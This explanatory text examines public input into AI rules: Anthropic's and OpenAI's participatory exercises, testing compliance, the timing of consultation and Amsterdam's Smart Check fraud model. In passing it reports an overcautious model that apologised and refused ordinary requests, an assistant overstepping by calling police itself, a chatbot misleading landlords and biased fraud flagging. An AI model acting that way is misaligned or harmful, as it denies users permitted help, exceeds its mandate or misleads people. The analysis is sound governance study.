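The city can enforce the rule about payments by never giving the assistant the power to change a payment. Most of what people want from an AI system is harder to build. For example, a panel might say that the assistant "shouldn't raise false hopes". Somebody then has to turn those words into something that changes the model's answers, and each person who rewrites them can alter their meaning.

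Two companies have published accounts of the whole process. In 2023 Anthropic invited members of the public to write principles and trained a model on them. In 2025 OpenAI asked people to judge sample answers and used the results to edit its Model Spec.

### Collective Constitutional AI

When Anthropic's experiment began, Claude's constitution was a list of 58 principles that the company's employees had put together, partly from sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Anthropic's partner, the Collective Intelligence Project, or CIP, was interested because written principles offered a direct way to steer a model, and the public could help to write them. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, describe what the two organisations did:

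1. They recruited 1,002 US adults, balanced by age, gender, income and region.
2. Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote on one another's short statements. They had to vote on 30 statements (agree, disagree or pass) before adding their own. In total they submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.
3. CIP moderated the statements, which left 275.
4. The researchers scored these by how widely different groups of voters agreed with them, and kept the highest scorers.
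5. They merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions for training.
6. Anthropic trained one model on the public's constitution and another on its own, keeping everything else the same.
7. The researchers compared the two models.

Participants did not discuss the statements with one another, although Anthropic called the process deliberative. Huang and colleagues suggest adding discussion in future, along with examples of a model's behaviour, so that people can connect an abstract principle to an actual answer.

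A strict filter limited recruitment to people who had discussed generative AI with friends or family in the past month and read news about it in the past four months. In a pilot without the filter, participants had submitted confused or irrelevant statements. Huang and colleagues assumed the filter would not bias the sample much, because 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. But many people who have heard of a product never read about it or discuss it, and some of them will first encounter AI when they claim a benefit.

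### Group-aware consensus

A simple majority vote would have let a large group overrule a small one. To prevent this, the researchers used a score called group-aware consensus. Polis first sorts participants into opinion groups by how they voted, and in this case it found two. The score for a statement is the probability that a random member of one group agrees with it, multiplied by the same probability for the other group:

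consensus = P(agree, group A) × P(agree, group B)

With more than two groups, the formula multiplies the probabilities for all of them. The lowest score among the statements the researchers kept was 0.723. Suppose the two groups are the same size. A statement that 86% of each group supports scores 0.86 × 0.86, or 0.74, and is kept. A statement that everyone in group A and 72% of group B support scores 1.00 × 0.72, or 0.72, and falls just short, although 86% of all participants support it.

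The researchers took statements from the top of the ranking until they had 95, the number of distinct ideas in Anthropic's own constitution, because they knew that training worked with a constitution of that length. The cut-off therefore did not reflect a judgement about how much agreement is enough. If Anthropic's constitution had been shorter, an idea would have needed more agreement to get into the public constitution.

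The formula protects opinion groups, which are not the same as affected communities. Suppose a community that makes up 2% of each group unanimously rejects a statement that everyone else supports. The statement scores 0.98 × 0.98, or 0.96, which equals the highest score in the exercise. A rule about disability could pass easily even if every disabled participant objected.

Selecting for consensus also leaves a constitution without guidance on the questions that divide people. One proposed statement would have made the AI put the common good ahead of individual preferences, and another would have made it put personal responsibility and liberty ahead of collective welfare. Neither won enough agreement to be included. Such splits were unusual, and on the median statement the gap between "agree" and "disagree" was about 75 percentage points. That may partly be because few people would vote against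 a statement such as "AI should be respectful".

### What the rewording lost

Anthropic's training method required principles in the form "Choose the response that is more X", but participants had written about what an AI should or should not do. The researchers tried to change as little as possible, but the new form still weakened some of the rules.

| Participants' statement | Principle used in training | What changed |
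|---|---|---|
| The AI should "never control, rule or lead humans" | "least likely to control, rule, or lead humans" | "Never" became "less than the alternative" |
| It should "always identify itself as an AI immediately" | "most identifies that the response is coming from an AI" | "Always" and "immediately" disappeared |
| It should "never override the law" | "as law abiding as possible" | An absolute limit became an aim |

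In training, a model compares two answers and picks the one that fits the rule better. If both answers break the rule, it still has to pick one, and the training rewards whichever breaks it less. After thousands of comparisons, the model may have learned to obey the rule nearly all the time, but a panel that wants the rule never to be broken should probably ask for something other than training.

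The researchers condensed participants' ten overlapping statements about bias and objectivity into four, so that an idea wouldn't get extra weight just because several people had submitted it without seeing one another's versions. But repetition can also show that an idea matters to people, and merging the statements lost some of that information. Anthropic wrote in *Collective Constitutional AI*, its first account of the experiment, from October 2023, that it wasn't sure it had made the right trade-off.

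Participants also never said what should happen when principles conflict. Under the public's constitution, the model should be as helpful as possible and as harmless as possible, but the model has to determine how to balance the two. That balance is much of the difficulty for the benefits assistant, since the most helpful answer about a claimant's chances is often also the riskiest.

### Training the model and comparing the results

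Once the principles were ready, Anthropic made further training choices that no participant saw. Its first attempts produced what it called "annoying models", one of which responded to "hey" by apologising for its earlier harmful answers. The training data had overemphasised harmlessness. Engineers fixed this by giving the harmlessness data less weight, and found that the weighting mattered much more than they had expected. The weighting affected how the model treated people in every conversation, but it was in neither constitution.

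Anthropic also had to choose the training prompts. A principle affects training only if it is relevant to some of them. Anthropic used the same prompts for both models, and later called this "likely a mistake", because some of the public's principles may have had no relevant prompts. For instance, a principle about people with disabilities teaches a model little if few of the prompts involve disability.

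About half of the ideas in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and accessibility, and more often described what a model should do than what it should avoid. The two models scored about the same on tests of knowledge (72.3% against 72.4%) and mathematics (85.6% against 85.2%).

The clearest difference was in bias. The researchers tested whether each model fell back on stereotypes when a question didn't give enough information to answer it. The model trained on the public's constitution was less biased on all nine dimensions, with especially large differences for disability and physical appearance. The models differed only in their constitutions, so the public's text is the likely cause. But with only one model of each kind, it's hard to know how much the result would vary if Anthropic repeated the training.

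The results on harm are too muddled to use. Based on human raters' choices, the public's model scored 0 and Anthropic's scored 22, a difference that was only just statistically significant. The score is labelled "harmfulness" in the results table, which would favour the public's model, but "harmlessness" in the text, which would favour Anthropic's. The text then describes the gap as a difference in helpfulness. Anthropic's earlier account reported no significant difference. On the usual version of this scale, which comes from chess ratings, a 22-point gap would be small whichever model it favoured, with one model winning about 53% of comparisons.

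Huang and colleagues acknowledge that none of these tests measured whether the model followed its constitution, but they did look for signs that it did. Two of them read both constitutions and wrote prompts that might bring out differences between the models. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained why scientists are confident that it was real, while the other model refused to answer. The public's model also tended to agree with its own principles when shown them, though a model can endorse a principle and still break it.

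Anthropic also doubted that the team could have trained the models without close help from the people who invented the method. A city or citizens' group that wants to repeat the experiment would therefore depend on a developer to do the technical work and make most of the choices hidden in it.

### What reached Claude

The experiment's models were for research, so uptake depends on whether Anthropic used the results in its products. In the Claude 3 model card, from March 2024, the company said it had added one principle informed by the exercise, which instructed Claude to be understanding of people with disabilities and accessible to them. One principle is a modest result from more than a thousand statements, but outsiders can match it to a line in the public's constitution. Meta has not made that kind of check possible for its forum on generative AI.

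Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic rewrites Claude’s guiding principles*, reported in January that Anthropic was moving away from training Claude on a simple list of principles. According to Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, the new constitution relies more on reasoning from priorities, with a few hard constraints such as a ban on helping with bioweapons. Askell and Carlsmith wrote it for the general-access versions of Claude and note that some specialised models don't fully fit it.

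No public record appears to show whether the disability principle, or anything else participants wrote, survived the rewrite. Comparing the two texts would not show this either, because half of the public's ideas were already in the company's 2023 constitution, and a shared idea could have come from either source.

The new format, a constitution that explains its principles, could include a citizens' jury's reasons and conditions, which don't fit in a list of one-line principles. For example, it could explain why the jury thought false hope was worse for a claimant who is about to sign a lease. But the longer and more interwoven the text becomes, the harder it is for jurors to find their own contribution in it.

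### OpenAI's exercise of August 2025

OpenAI began with examples instead of principles. For *Collective alignment* (2025), it recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. They had to be able to read English but could write in their own language. Each reviewed five to 20 prompts on which people might reasonably disagree about the best answer. For every prompt, they ranked four possible answers, explained the ranking, scored criteria that OpenAI had written and added their own.

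To find out where participants disagreed with the Model Spec, OpenAI had a reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, read the Spec and rank the same answers according to it. The model's rankings agreed with participants' about 80% of the time. If OpenAI counted agreement by pairs of answers, a random ranking would have scored 50%. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

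The 80% figure measures agreement with one model's interpretation of the Spec, and another model might interpret it differently. OpenAI also points out that the ranking model had already learned from data about human preferences. Its rankings may therefore have matched participants' preferences partly because it could predict what people like, regardless of the Spec.

OpenAI then looked for changes to the Spec that would reduce the disagreements, in two ways:

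- A reasoning model studied the disagreements, proposed new wording and tested whether the ranking model agreed with participants more often when it used that wording.
- A researcher read participants' responses and proposed changes. A reasoning model then judged whether their written explanations supported each one, contradicted it or had nothing to do with it.

The automated method can handle far more responses, but it missed things. In one conversation, the researcher realised that participants would want the model to recognise an indirect sign of suicidal intent, but the automated method did not identify this. The method is also circular if nobody checks it on new examples, because wording can improve the match with a thousand people's past rankings without expressing anything they believe.

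### What OpenAI accepted and refused

OpenAI staff then weighed the proposals against safety policy, planned product changes and risks the data could not show. The company said changes to rules with more authority in the Spec were less likely to be accepted. The public therefore had the most influence over defaults that users or developers could change anyway.

OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consultancy's summary, lists one change that OpenAI adopted and two that it did not. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) also reports the change on political content.

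The adopted change clarified the existing wording. The old wording allowed "general persuasive political content", which left it unclear whether "general" described the subject or the audience. The new wording allows content for a broad or unspecified audience, even if it concerns a particular politician, party or campaign. The change kept the ban on exploiting the characteristics of a person or group to manipulate them.

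Many participants also wanted political content tailored to particular people, which OpenAI refused because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale. A large share supported erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI said it was willing to allow this in principle, but only after more research and work on safeguards. The Model Spec of October 2025 (OpenAI, 2025) still barred the model from writing erotica outside contexts such as art, history or science. OpenAI also noted there that users had been asking for a "grown-up mode" since May 2024, so participants told it little new on this point.

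The reasons for refusing are good. A person who ranks four answers to one prompt can't see what happens when a campaign sends a different message to each of ten million voters. But OpenAI overruled participants partly because of risks it had not asked them to consider. It acknowledges that they judged answers in isolation, for example by judging erotica without considering children's safety. OpenAI could have explained the risks in a deliberative exercise, and some participants might then have agreed with the refusal or suggested a safeguard.

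OpenAI never showed participants the final proposals. It concedes that it may have misinterpreted what they meant, and that it could only be sure by asking them.

### Whether the edits appeared

On 12 September 2025, 16 days after publishing its collective alignment exercise, OpenAI updated the Model Spec, partly in response to public input. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* lists "several other improvements based on public input" from the collective alignment process, but doesn't itemise them. The notes on the updates of October 2025, December 2025 and August 2026 don't mention the process, although OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* described it in March 2026 as something the company was still investing in.

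Some passages in the October 2025 Spec fit the exercise's findings well. In one example, the model is asked for a paragraph criticising "conversion therapy", and refusing counts as a violation. Participants had disagreed with the Spec on criticism of pseudoscience, among other areas. In another passage, the model should respond supportively to indirect signs of suicidal intent, as when a user who has lost a job and can't pay the rent asks where to buy rope. The researcher had inferred that participants would want this. But OpenAI was consulting mental health experts at the time, and either passage could have had another origin.

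Editing the Spec also does not by itself change how a model behaves. OpenAI wrote in the same version that its production models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, and the published account of the exercise contains no comparison of a model's behaviour before and after the edits.

### Principles or examples

| | Collective Constitutional AI | OpenAI's exercise |
|---|---|---|
| What participants did | Wrote principles and voted on other people's | Ranked answers and explained why |
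| Who chose the subjects | Mostly participants, within the moderators' limits | OpenAI, by choosing the prompts |
| How their views became rules | Researchers merged and reworded their statements | Researchers or a model inferred rules from their rankings |
| What changed | A research model, then one principle for Claude | Some of the wording in a specification already in use |
| What remained unchecked | Whether the model followed the principles | Whether participants endorsed the edits, and whether the models changed |

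People who write principles can raise a subject that the company hasn't thought of, but their words may be too vague to settle a real case. Examples show what people want in a particular situation, but someone else has to decide which general rule explains their choices, and several rules may fit.

A panel for the benefits assistant could do both, and check the result. Suppose the panel says that the assistant shouldn't raise false hopes, and an engineer turns this into "Do not tell a claimant that she is likely to qualify." The panel then reads a new conversation in which a claimant who earns half the income limit asks about food aid, and the assistant tells her nothing about her chances. Members object, because they only meant that it shouldn't promise anything. The engineer rewrites the rule: "If the claimant's stated income is below the limit, say that she may qualify and list what a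 caseworker still has to check."

The agency can test whether the new wording keeps the panel's meaning. It prepares 20 more conversations, with a mix of good and bad answers from the assistant. The panel marks each answer as acceptable or not, and so does someone who has seen only the written rule. If their marks match on 19 conversations, the wording has probably kept the panel's meaning. If they match on only 12, it has lost much of that meaning, since random marking would produce about ten matches. The test would take an afternoon, and neither company's exercise included anything like it.

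### Rules that training cannot carry

Moderation in the Anthropic experiment removed some substantive proposals as well as nonsense and duplicates. Huang and colleagues explain that they rejected "The AI should report illegal activity" because a model can't report anything, so changing its constitution would have no effect. They rejected a request for the AI to keep up with current events for a similar reason, since that takes more than a constitution. Another rejected proposal, to bar people with a criminal record from using the product, concerned access rather than the model's values.

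These statements would not have worked as training principles, but whether an AI system should report its users to the authorities is an important question of values. The technical objection is also weaker now that developers can give a model tools, such as the ability to send an email. OpenAI's staff have since decided a related case themselves. In an example in the October 2025 Spec, a user is frightened by a stranger outside the house, and the assistant oversteps if it contacts the police instead of advising the user to call them. Moderators should pass such statements on to whoever controls the tools, rather than delete them because they don't fit the training method.

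Other rules also need something besides training:

| Rule for the benefits assistant | Where to put it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Explain the rules without lecturing | Training or written instructions | It concerns tone, which no simple filter can recognise |
| Link only to official websites | An output filter | Software can check every link against a list |
| Never change a payment | Permissions | Without access to payments, the assistant can't do it even by mistake |
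| Quote the current benefit rates | Data | What the model learned in training goes out of date |
| Call back within one working day | Staff procedures | The model doesn't employ the staff |

Training suits rules that require judgement, if an occasional lapse is tolerable. When a single failure would be serious, the agency should look for a way to make the act impossible and use training only as a backup. Filters fall somewhere in between, because a filter for links can be exact, but one for "false hope" would have to be another model, which would make its own errors.

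OpenAI divides the work in a similar way. It handles much of the spam and fraud outside the model, because a polite email may be harmless or part of a scam depending on what someone does with it afterwards. For sensitive conversations, OpenAI's notes for October 2025 describe a router that moves the parts showing signs of acute distress to a model better able to deal with them. A panel's rule about distress would therefore have to cover the router as well as the model, because the better model never receives those parts if the router misses the signs.

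### Testing whether the system complies

A rule is easier to test if someone has decided what would count as breaking it. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) calls this turning principles into "a measurable signal", and applies it to the Spec's commitment to objectivity. ChatGPT answered questions, some politically loaded, and a second language model graded the answers. According to *The Verge*'s report, reposted as *OpenAI is trying to clamp down on ‘bias’ in ChatGPT* (2025), an answer lost marks if it put the user's phrase in scare quotes, amplified a political stance, gave an opinion as the chatbot's own, covered only one side or declined to engage.

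Whoever writes the grading criteria has to interpret the principle. OpenAI's staff, for example, decided that scare quotes dismiss a user's view and that refusing to discuss a subject counts as bias. Participants in OpenAI's August exercise wrote criteria for individual answers, and a citizens' panel could write them for its own rule. The panel, rather than the developer adopting the rule, would then define what counts as breaking it.

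Using a model as the grader makes large tests affordable, but its mistakes can distort the result. Suppose the assistant raises false hopes in 1% of its answers, and the grader catches 90% of these but wrongly flags 2% of the acceptable answers. In a test of 10,000 answers, it flags 90 of the 100 bad ones and 198 of the 9,900 good ones. The agency would report a failure rate of 2.9%, nearly three times the true rate.

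It can correct for this if panel members check a sample of the grader's decisions and estimate its two error rates:

true rate = (reported rate − false alarm rate) / (catch rate − false alarm rate)

Here that is (0.0288 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02), or 1%. The accuracy of the correction depends on the accuracy of the estimates. If the panel put the false alarm rate at 2.5% instead of 2%, the same test would give an estimated failure rate of about 0.4%. If the difference between 0.4% and 1% matters for a rule, people would have to read every answer the grader flags, which here is 288 answers.

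The test must also include situations where the rule applies. Anthropic's mistake with its training prompts can happen here too, since a thousand questions about office opening hours would not show whether the assistant raises false hopes. Testers can start with the panel's own examples, then write harder versions to try to make the assistant break the rule. Rules enforced outside the model need other tests. Someone can instruct the assistant to change a payment and confirm that the system blocks the attempt, or ask for a callback and time how long it takes.

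A good score doesn't show that the public's rule made any difference, because the assistant might have behaved just as well without it. To find out, the agency would run the same test on two versions of the assistant that are identical except for the rule. If both versions raise false hopes in 1% of answers, the rule has had no measurable effect, however prominent it is in the specification. The Anthropic experiment compared its two models this way, which is the best feature of its design.

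The agency also has to repeat its tests. OpenAI's release notes list five changes to its everyday "Instant" models between January and May 2026, most of them to style and tone, any of which could have changed how hopeful an answer sounds. OpenAI has published prompts for checking how well models follow the Spec (*Sharing the latest Model Spec*, 2025). Publishing them lets outsiders run the same check, but it also lets a developer train a model to pass. A city that relies on a supplier's model should therefore publish some of its panel's test conversations, keep the rest private, and run both sets whenever the supplier changes the model.

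## When is public input early enough to change the design?

Public input is early enough if the organisation is still willing to spend the time and money needed to reverse the decision in question. A week before the benefits assistant launches, a panel can still ask for a rule against giving false hope, and an engineer can add it to the assistant's instructions that afternoon. But if the panel thinks the city should hire more caseworkers instead of using an assistant, it needs to say so before the city signs a contract.

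### The order in which decisions close

The table gives a typical order for the benefits assistant. The costs are rough estimates that apply if the city builds on an outside supplier's model.

| Decision | What the public can still change | What reversal costs once the decision has closed |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to build | Choose more staff, simpler forms or no change at all | Everything spent so far, and possibly rehiring the staff the assistant replaced |
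| Goal | Have it find benefits people are missing, or look for fraud | New data, tests and legal checks, with little of the old work reusable |
| Supplier and contract | Who provides the model, who may inspect it and how the city can leave | Exit fees, a new tender and months of delay |
| Data | Which records it sees and which traits it never receives | Days if it only searches the data, but retraining and new tests if it learned from them |
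| Specification | What it may say and must not infer | Hours for an instruction, far longer for a habit the developer trained into the model |
| Thresholds | How sure it must be before it answers or flags a case | Minutes for the number, plus tests and staff for any extra reviews |
| Interface | Notices, wording and how to reach a person | Days or weeks of design work |
| Launch | Delay it, limit it to a pilot or stop it | Repairing harm to claimants, and finding another service for people who rely on it |

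The order of decisions can vary. An agency that has just seen an impressive demonstration may choose the supplier first and look for a goal afterwards. Decisions also don't become harder to reverse at a steady rate, so a panel that meets a month before launch can still settle the thresholds but will struggle to change the goal.

Most participation seems to happen at about that point. *Participatory AI* (Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis of published projects and interviews with AI practitioners, which found that most efforts to involve people came after developers had made the core decisions about a system's architecture. Developers make some decisions before the city begins. Training the largest models costs more than a billion dollars, and Elmqvist and colleagues think no community process can realistically take part in that. They concentrate on the systems that other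 organisations build on top of these models, where communities have more influence over the data and how people use the system.

Ending a system after launch can take years. The Dutch government began using SyRI, a secret system for detecting welfare fraud, in 2014, despite major objections from the data protection authority and the Council of State. It took a court case to end its use (Vervloesem, 2020, *How Dutch activists got an invasive fraud detection algorithm banned*).

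### The Collingridge dilemma

People who are asked early know less about what they are judging, so earlier consultation is not always better. David Collingridge described this problem in 1980 as the "dilemma of control". When a technology is new, society can still change it but can't foresee its harmful effects well enough to know what to change. By the time the effects are clear, the technology has become difficult to change.

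Suppose the city asks residents about the benefits assistant before anyone has built it. They probably won't predict that claimants will ask it whether to move in with a partner. Two years after launch, everybody knows this, but the city has closed its phone line and trained its staff around the assistant. *Social Control of Technological Risks* adds that groups with an interest in keeping a technology grow up around it, which makes late changes politically difficult too. For the assistant, these groups might include the supplier, the managers who promised savings and the claimants who like using it late at night.

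Collingridge recommended decisions that people can correct or reverse if they turn out to be wrong, because he didn't think better forecasting would solve this problem. Demos Helsinki, a Finnish think tank, similarly favours "experimental governance", in which the people involved start working together early and continue as they learn. For the benefits assistant, this could mean three rounds of consultation. Before the city invites bids, residents would consider whether to build it and for what purpose. They would then try a prototype and set its rules and thresholds. After a limited pilot, they would see the results and advise on the launch.

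Reversibility costs money, but the city can compare that cost with what it might save. Suppose a five-year contract costs €200,000 a year, and the supplier wants an extra €40,000 for a clause that lets the city leave after the first year. Leaving then would save €800,000, so the clause is worth buying if there is more than a 5% chance (40,000 / 800,000) that the city will want to leave. For a kind of system the city has never used, the chance is probably above 5%.

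Several rounds with a prototype won't remove the dilemma. A pilot can easily miss rare harms. If the assistant gives a disastrous answer in one in 5,000 conversations, a pilot of 1,600 conversations has about a 73% chance of containing no such answer (0.9998 to the power of 1,600). The harms a pilot does reveal fall on real claimants. A prototype also attracts supporters, because by then somebody's career depends on it.

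### The Gunning principles

English law has a fairly precise test of whether a public body has consulted people at the right time and in the right way. It comes from a 1985 case about a London council, Brent, that planned to close and merge schools. Most parents received a short document on 4 or 5 June, with very little about costs, and had to reply by 15 June. The parents' barrister, Stephen Sedley, proposed four requirements that courts have since adopted as the Gunning principles, after the name of the case. The explanations below apply them to the benefits assistant:

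- Formative stage. The body must consult while its proposals can still change. The city must be able to drop the assistant if it is consulting on whether to have one.
- Enough information. The body must give reasons that let people respond intelligently. For the assistant, these would include what it does and how often the prototype was wrong.
- Enough time. People need long enough to consider the proposal and reply, which for claimants may include time to get advice.
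- Conscientious consideration. The body must take the responses into account before it finalises the decision.

Courts sometimes also expect the consulting body to mention the realistic alternatives it rejected and explain why. This matters for AI systems, because people who are shown only the assistant can't compare it with hiring five more caseworkers.

The principles don't cover the earliest conversations. *Secretary of State for Work and Pensions v Eveleigh and others* (2023) concerned a survey that asked disabled people about their lives before the government wrote its National Disability Strategy. The High Court had treated the survey as an unlawful consultation, partly because people learned so little about what the strategy might contain. The Court of Appeal disagreed because there was no proposal yet, so the government had nothing more to tell them. In its view, the principles apply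 when a body proposes a specific decision that is likely to affect a particular person or group directly, usually for the worse. The proposal must still be open to influence but "crystallised" enough for the body to explain it.

This is a sensible test of fairness, but it doesn't cover the earliest stage. The question of whether to build an AI system is most open when a city asks residents what they want from its benefits service, yet the principles don't protect residents at that point. They start to apply once officials have a proposal, and by then the officials may have chosen a goal and spoken to suppliers. A model that selects claimants for investigation would also fit the court's description better than an assistant that answers questions.

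The common law doesn't impose a general duty to consult. The duty can come from a statute, from a promise or settled practice, or from circumstances in which failing to consult would be conspicuously unfair. It is less settled whether the Gunning principles bind a public body that consults voluntarily. The Court of Appeal later held that asking an interested party about a fairly definite proposal does not always trigger them, according to Inner Temple Library's *Seeking views on “sufficiently crystallised” proposals will not always engage Gunning requirements* (2025). This law doesn't cover companies such as Meta and OpenAI, but the four questions are still worth asking about their consultations.

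### What courts count as a closed mind

According to a High Court ruling on school inspections, quoted by Goudie (2025) in *Consultation*, a public body may lawfully have a favourite option when it consults. But it crosses a "red line" if it has closed its mind to any changes.

Proving that a body has crossed that line is hard. In the High Court case *Police and Crime Commissioner for the West Midlands* (2024), the Home Secretary had announced on 6 December 2023 that he would transfer the commissioner's powers to the region's mayor. Two days later, the commissioner's solicitors pointed out that the Home Secretary had overlooked a legal duty to consult. He opened a consultation on 20 December, closed it on 31 January and reached the same decision on 6 February. In the meantime, officials had described their options as ways of "delivering" the transfer, and the Home Secretary had circulated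 draft legislation.

The judge still did not find that the minister had a closed mind. He wanted "clear pointers" that the minister would not consider the question on its merits, and a political preference was not enough. The draft could have been a sensible precaution, and there was evidence that officials had examined the responses as they arrived. But the consultation document gave too little information, because it never explained why the minister thought the transfer met the legal conditions. A judge can find a gap like that much more easily than he can establish what a minister was thinking. The court quashed the decision, and the Home Secretary lost his appeal, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Home Office loses appeal over quashing of transfer* (2024).

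Legal challenges alleging that an official had already made a decision before consulting do sometimes succeed. The case notes on *Regina v Brent London Borough Council ex parte Gunning* mention a 2003 ruling for residents of Partingdale Lane in London, who complained that a councillor had already made up his mind about reopening their road. The Consultation Institute's *Predisposition or predetermination* lists kinds of evidence that attract scrutiny, such as statements that objections will make no difference, internal papers that show a settled result, and a final report that does not address anything people said. The institute, which trains public bodies, also gives a hypothetical example of consulting too late, in which an authority approves a route and signs the contractor, then asks the public what colour to paint the lane markings.

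Lambeth council consulted residents in several rounds from 2022 about traffic in West Dulwich, south London. It then tried restricting traffic under experimental orders that would expire after 18 months unless it acted. Many of the consultation questions asked how to carry out the scheme rather than whether to. The High Court (2025) accepted this because people could object in other ways, including in free-text answers and a petition. It would find a consultation unlawful only if something had gone "clearly and radically wrong" with the process as a whole.

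Lambeth lost anyway. The BBC's *Low-traffic neighbourhood unlawful* reports that the council failed to consider a 53-page dossier from residents before the traffic trial began. The judge also criticised the council for believing that the first consultation mattered less because a second would follow, according to GB News' *Mike Parry erupts at 'outrageous cash cow' LTN scheme*. A city that plans three rounds of deliberation on an AI system could easily make the same mistake about the first round.

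### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam seriously consulted benefit recipients on an AI system well before it went live, but went ahead against their advice. The system, Smart Check, scored applications for social assistance and selected which ones to investigate. Investigators could demand bank records or visit an applicant's home unannounced, and by the city's own figures, more than half of their investigations of applications found nothing wrong.

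The city began designing Smart Check in 2019, hoping to investigate fewer people and to choose them more fairly. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), staff first presented the system in autumn 2021 to the Participation Council, a group of up to 15 benefit recipients and advocates who advised the city on welfare. Staff explained the system's purpose, data and bias tests, and two more meetings followed.

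In March 2022 the council advised the city to stop. The account on openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, gives three objections:

- Using variables such as year of birth to predict fraud was discriminatory.
- Processing so much personal data was disproportionate. The council's letter noted that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.
- The city was using algorithms on citizens' data without transparency or democratic control.

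The city removed age and other variables that might introduce bias, leaving 15, and continued the project. The council stopped engaging with it. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, later said he doubted the council would ever have supported it.

In May 2022 the city tested the model on recent applications, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* found that the model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. Caseworkers were biased too, but they more often wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals.

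Engineers tried to correct the model by changing how much each past case counted in its training. They gave Western nationals more weight and non-Western nationals less among cases that had deserved investigation, and did the opposite among cases that hadn't. The gap between the two groups almost disappeared.

This correction depended on the city's definition of "fair", which was that the model should wrongly flag the same share of every group. In one set of results, the first model wrongly flagged 17.7% of non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of Dutch ones, so it looked unfair to the non-Dutch. But of the people it flagged, 39.6% of the Dutch and 33.3% of the non-Dutch had been flagged wrongly, so by that measure it looked unfair to the Dutch. If the groups really differ in how often their applications deserve investigation, improving one measure makes another worse. Benefit recipients could have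 helped choose between these measures if they had still been taking part.

The pilot scored nearly 1,600 real applications in 2023 and ended that August. The elected city council learned of the project only in March of that year. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model increased the number of investigations and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. The bias returned in the opposite direction, and women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged. The city says the model seemed to perform better than the old method and calls the bias analysis inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports' account is more detailed and uses results that the city supplied.

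In early November 2023 Hans de Zwart, a researcher who had been advising the city, recommended stopping the project. Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman in charge, ended it later that month because the city couldn't rule out discrimination, and the city council agreed on 17 April 2024. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on a contract with the consultancy Deloitte. It went back to relying on its caseworkers, even though it had found biases in their decisions.

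The city says citizen participation played a "crucial role". It did in the choice of variables, since outsiders can trace the removal of age to the council's advice. The decision to stop Smart Check is harder to credit to the council, because it came 20 months later and after a failed pilot. The council had plenty of information and time, and the project team knew the city would cancel Smart Check if they couldn't correct its bias. So the city was willing to stop based on test results, but apparently not based on the objection that Smart Check shouldn't score claimants at all.

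The city had settled on its goal even earlier. Advocates for benefit recipients were more worried about the cost of living and the paperwork, and de Zwart asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to assistance but hadn't applied. The city could easily have switched to that goal in 2019.

### Communities that set the criteria first

Researchers in Montréal asked people what a good result would be before adjusting the model. *The urban right to AI* (Mushkani, 2026) describes two years of work with 30 community organisations on an AI system that generates images of public spaces. The organisations contributed 634 concepts, which became six criteria. Participants then made 37,710 comparisons between pairs of images, which the researchers used to adjust Stable Diffusion XL, an existing image generator.

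Residents later compared the original model with the adjusted one, which was built on the communities' criteria. More than half of their 2,100 judgements (1,100) were neutral. Of the other 1,000, 700 favoured the adjusted model and 300 favoured the original. Mushkani interprets the neutral answers as a sign of questions that people still need to discuss, rather than a fault in the data.

The early input clearly changed this system, and the comparison with the original model shows by how much. But the stakes were much lower than in Amsterdam, because this system produced pictures of streets, while a mistake in Amsterdam could delay someone's rent. The researchers could also build the project around participation from the start, whereas Amsterdam's staff also had to run a welfare department.

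On the Porch, a local information chatbot in Boston, is closer to the benefits assistant. Community organisations in the Dorchester neighbourhood chose its sources before its launch. *Governments Can Use AI to Repair Public Trust* (Gordon, 2026) contrasts it with New York's MyCity chatbot, which launched in 2023 and wrongly told landlords that they could refuse tenants with housing vouchers. New York had taken MyCity down by September 2026. On the Porch was about to open that October, so there is no evidence yet that its answers are better.

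Cases where early input stopped a system from being built are harder to document. If residents talk a city out of an idea at the first meeting, there is no model to test, and often nobody writes up the decision.

### What late input can still change

Late input isn't always symbolic, although critics of late consultation have a good deal of evidence. DemNext reports Chwalisz's warning that by the time public debate catches up with AI, defaults have already shaped the norms. Smart Check is a case where late input could still have helped. It flagged any application that scored above 0.56, and Lighthouse Reports thinks the city could easily have fixed the excess of investigations by raising that threshold. A panel that saw the pilot's results could have asked for this in the final month. It isn't clear that any threshold would have fixed the bias, but the panel could also have recommended against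 a launch.

People can also judge a working system better than an idea. The Brussels jury on electricity cuts had nothing to try out. With a prototype of the benefits assistant, a claimant can type her own question and see whether the answer would have misled her. She may find that the assistant needs to hand over to a caseworker in a situation the designers hadn't considered. OpenAI held its 2025 exercise on a specification already in use and still changed some of the wording afterwards.

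Late changes do little to satisfy people who object to a system's whole purpose. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* describes a study of how benefit recipients see AI in welfare decisions. A hypothetical right of appeal raised their trust only slightly and did not change their basic opposition. People who don't receive benefits overestimated how much recipients trust AI, even when the researchers paid them to guess accurately. Officials who expect a late safeguard to win claimants over may be overestimating that trust too.

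Lessons from a failed system can at least inform decisions about the next one. Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser in Amsterdam, said in 2025 that the city would not use AI to evaluate welfare applicants again. The Participation Council can't hold the city to this, because the council was discontinued in 2024.

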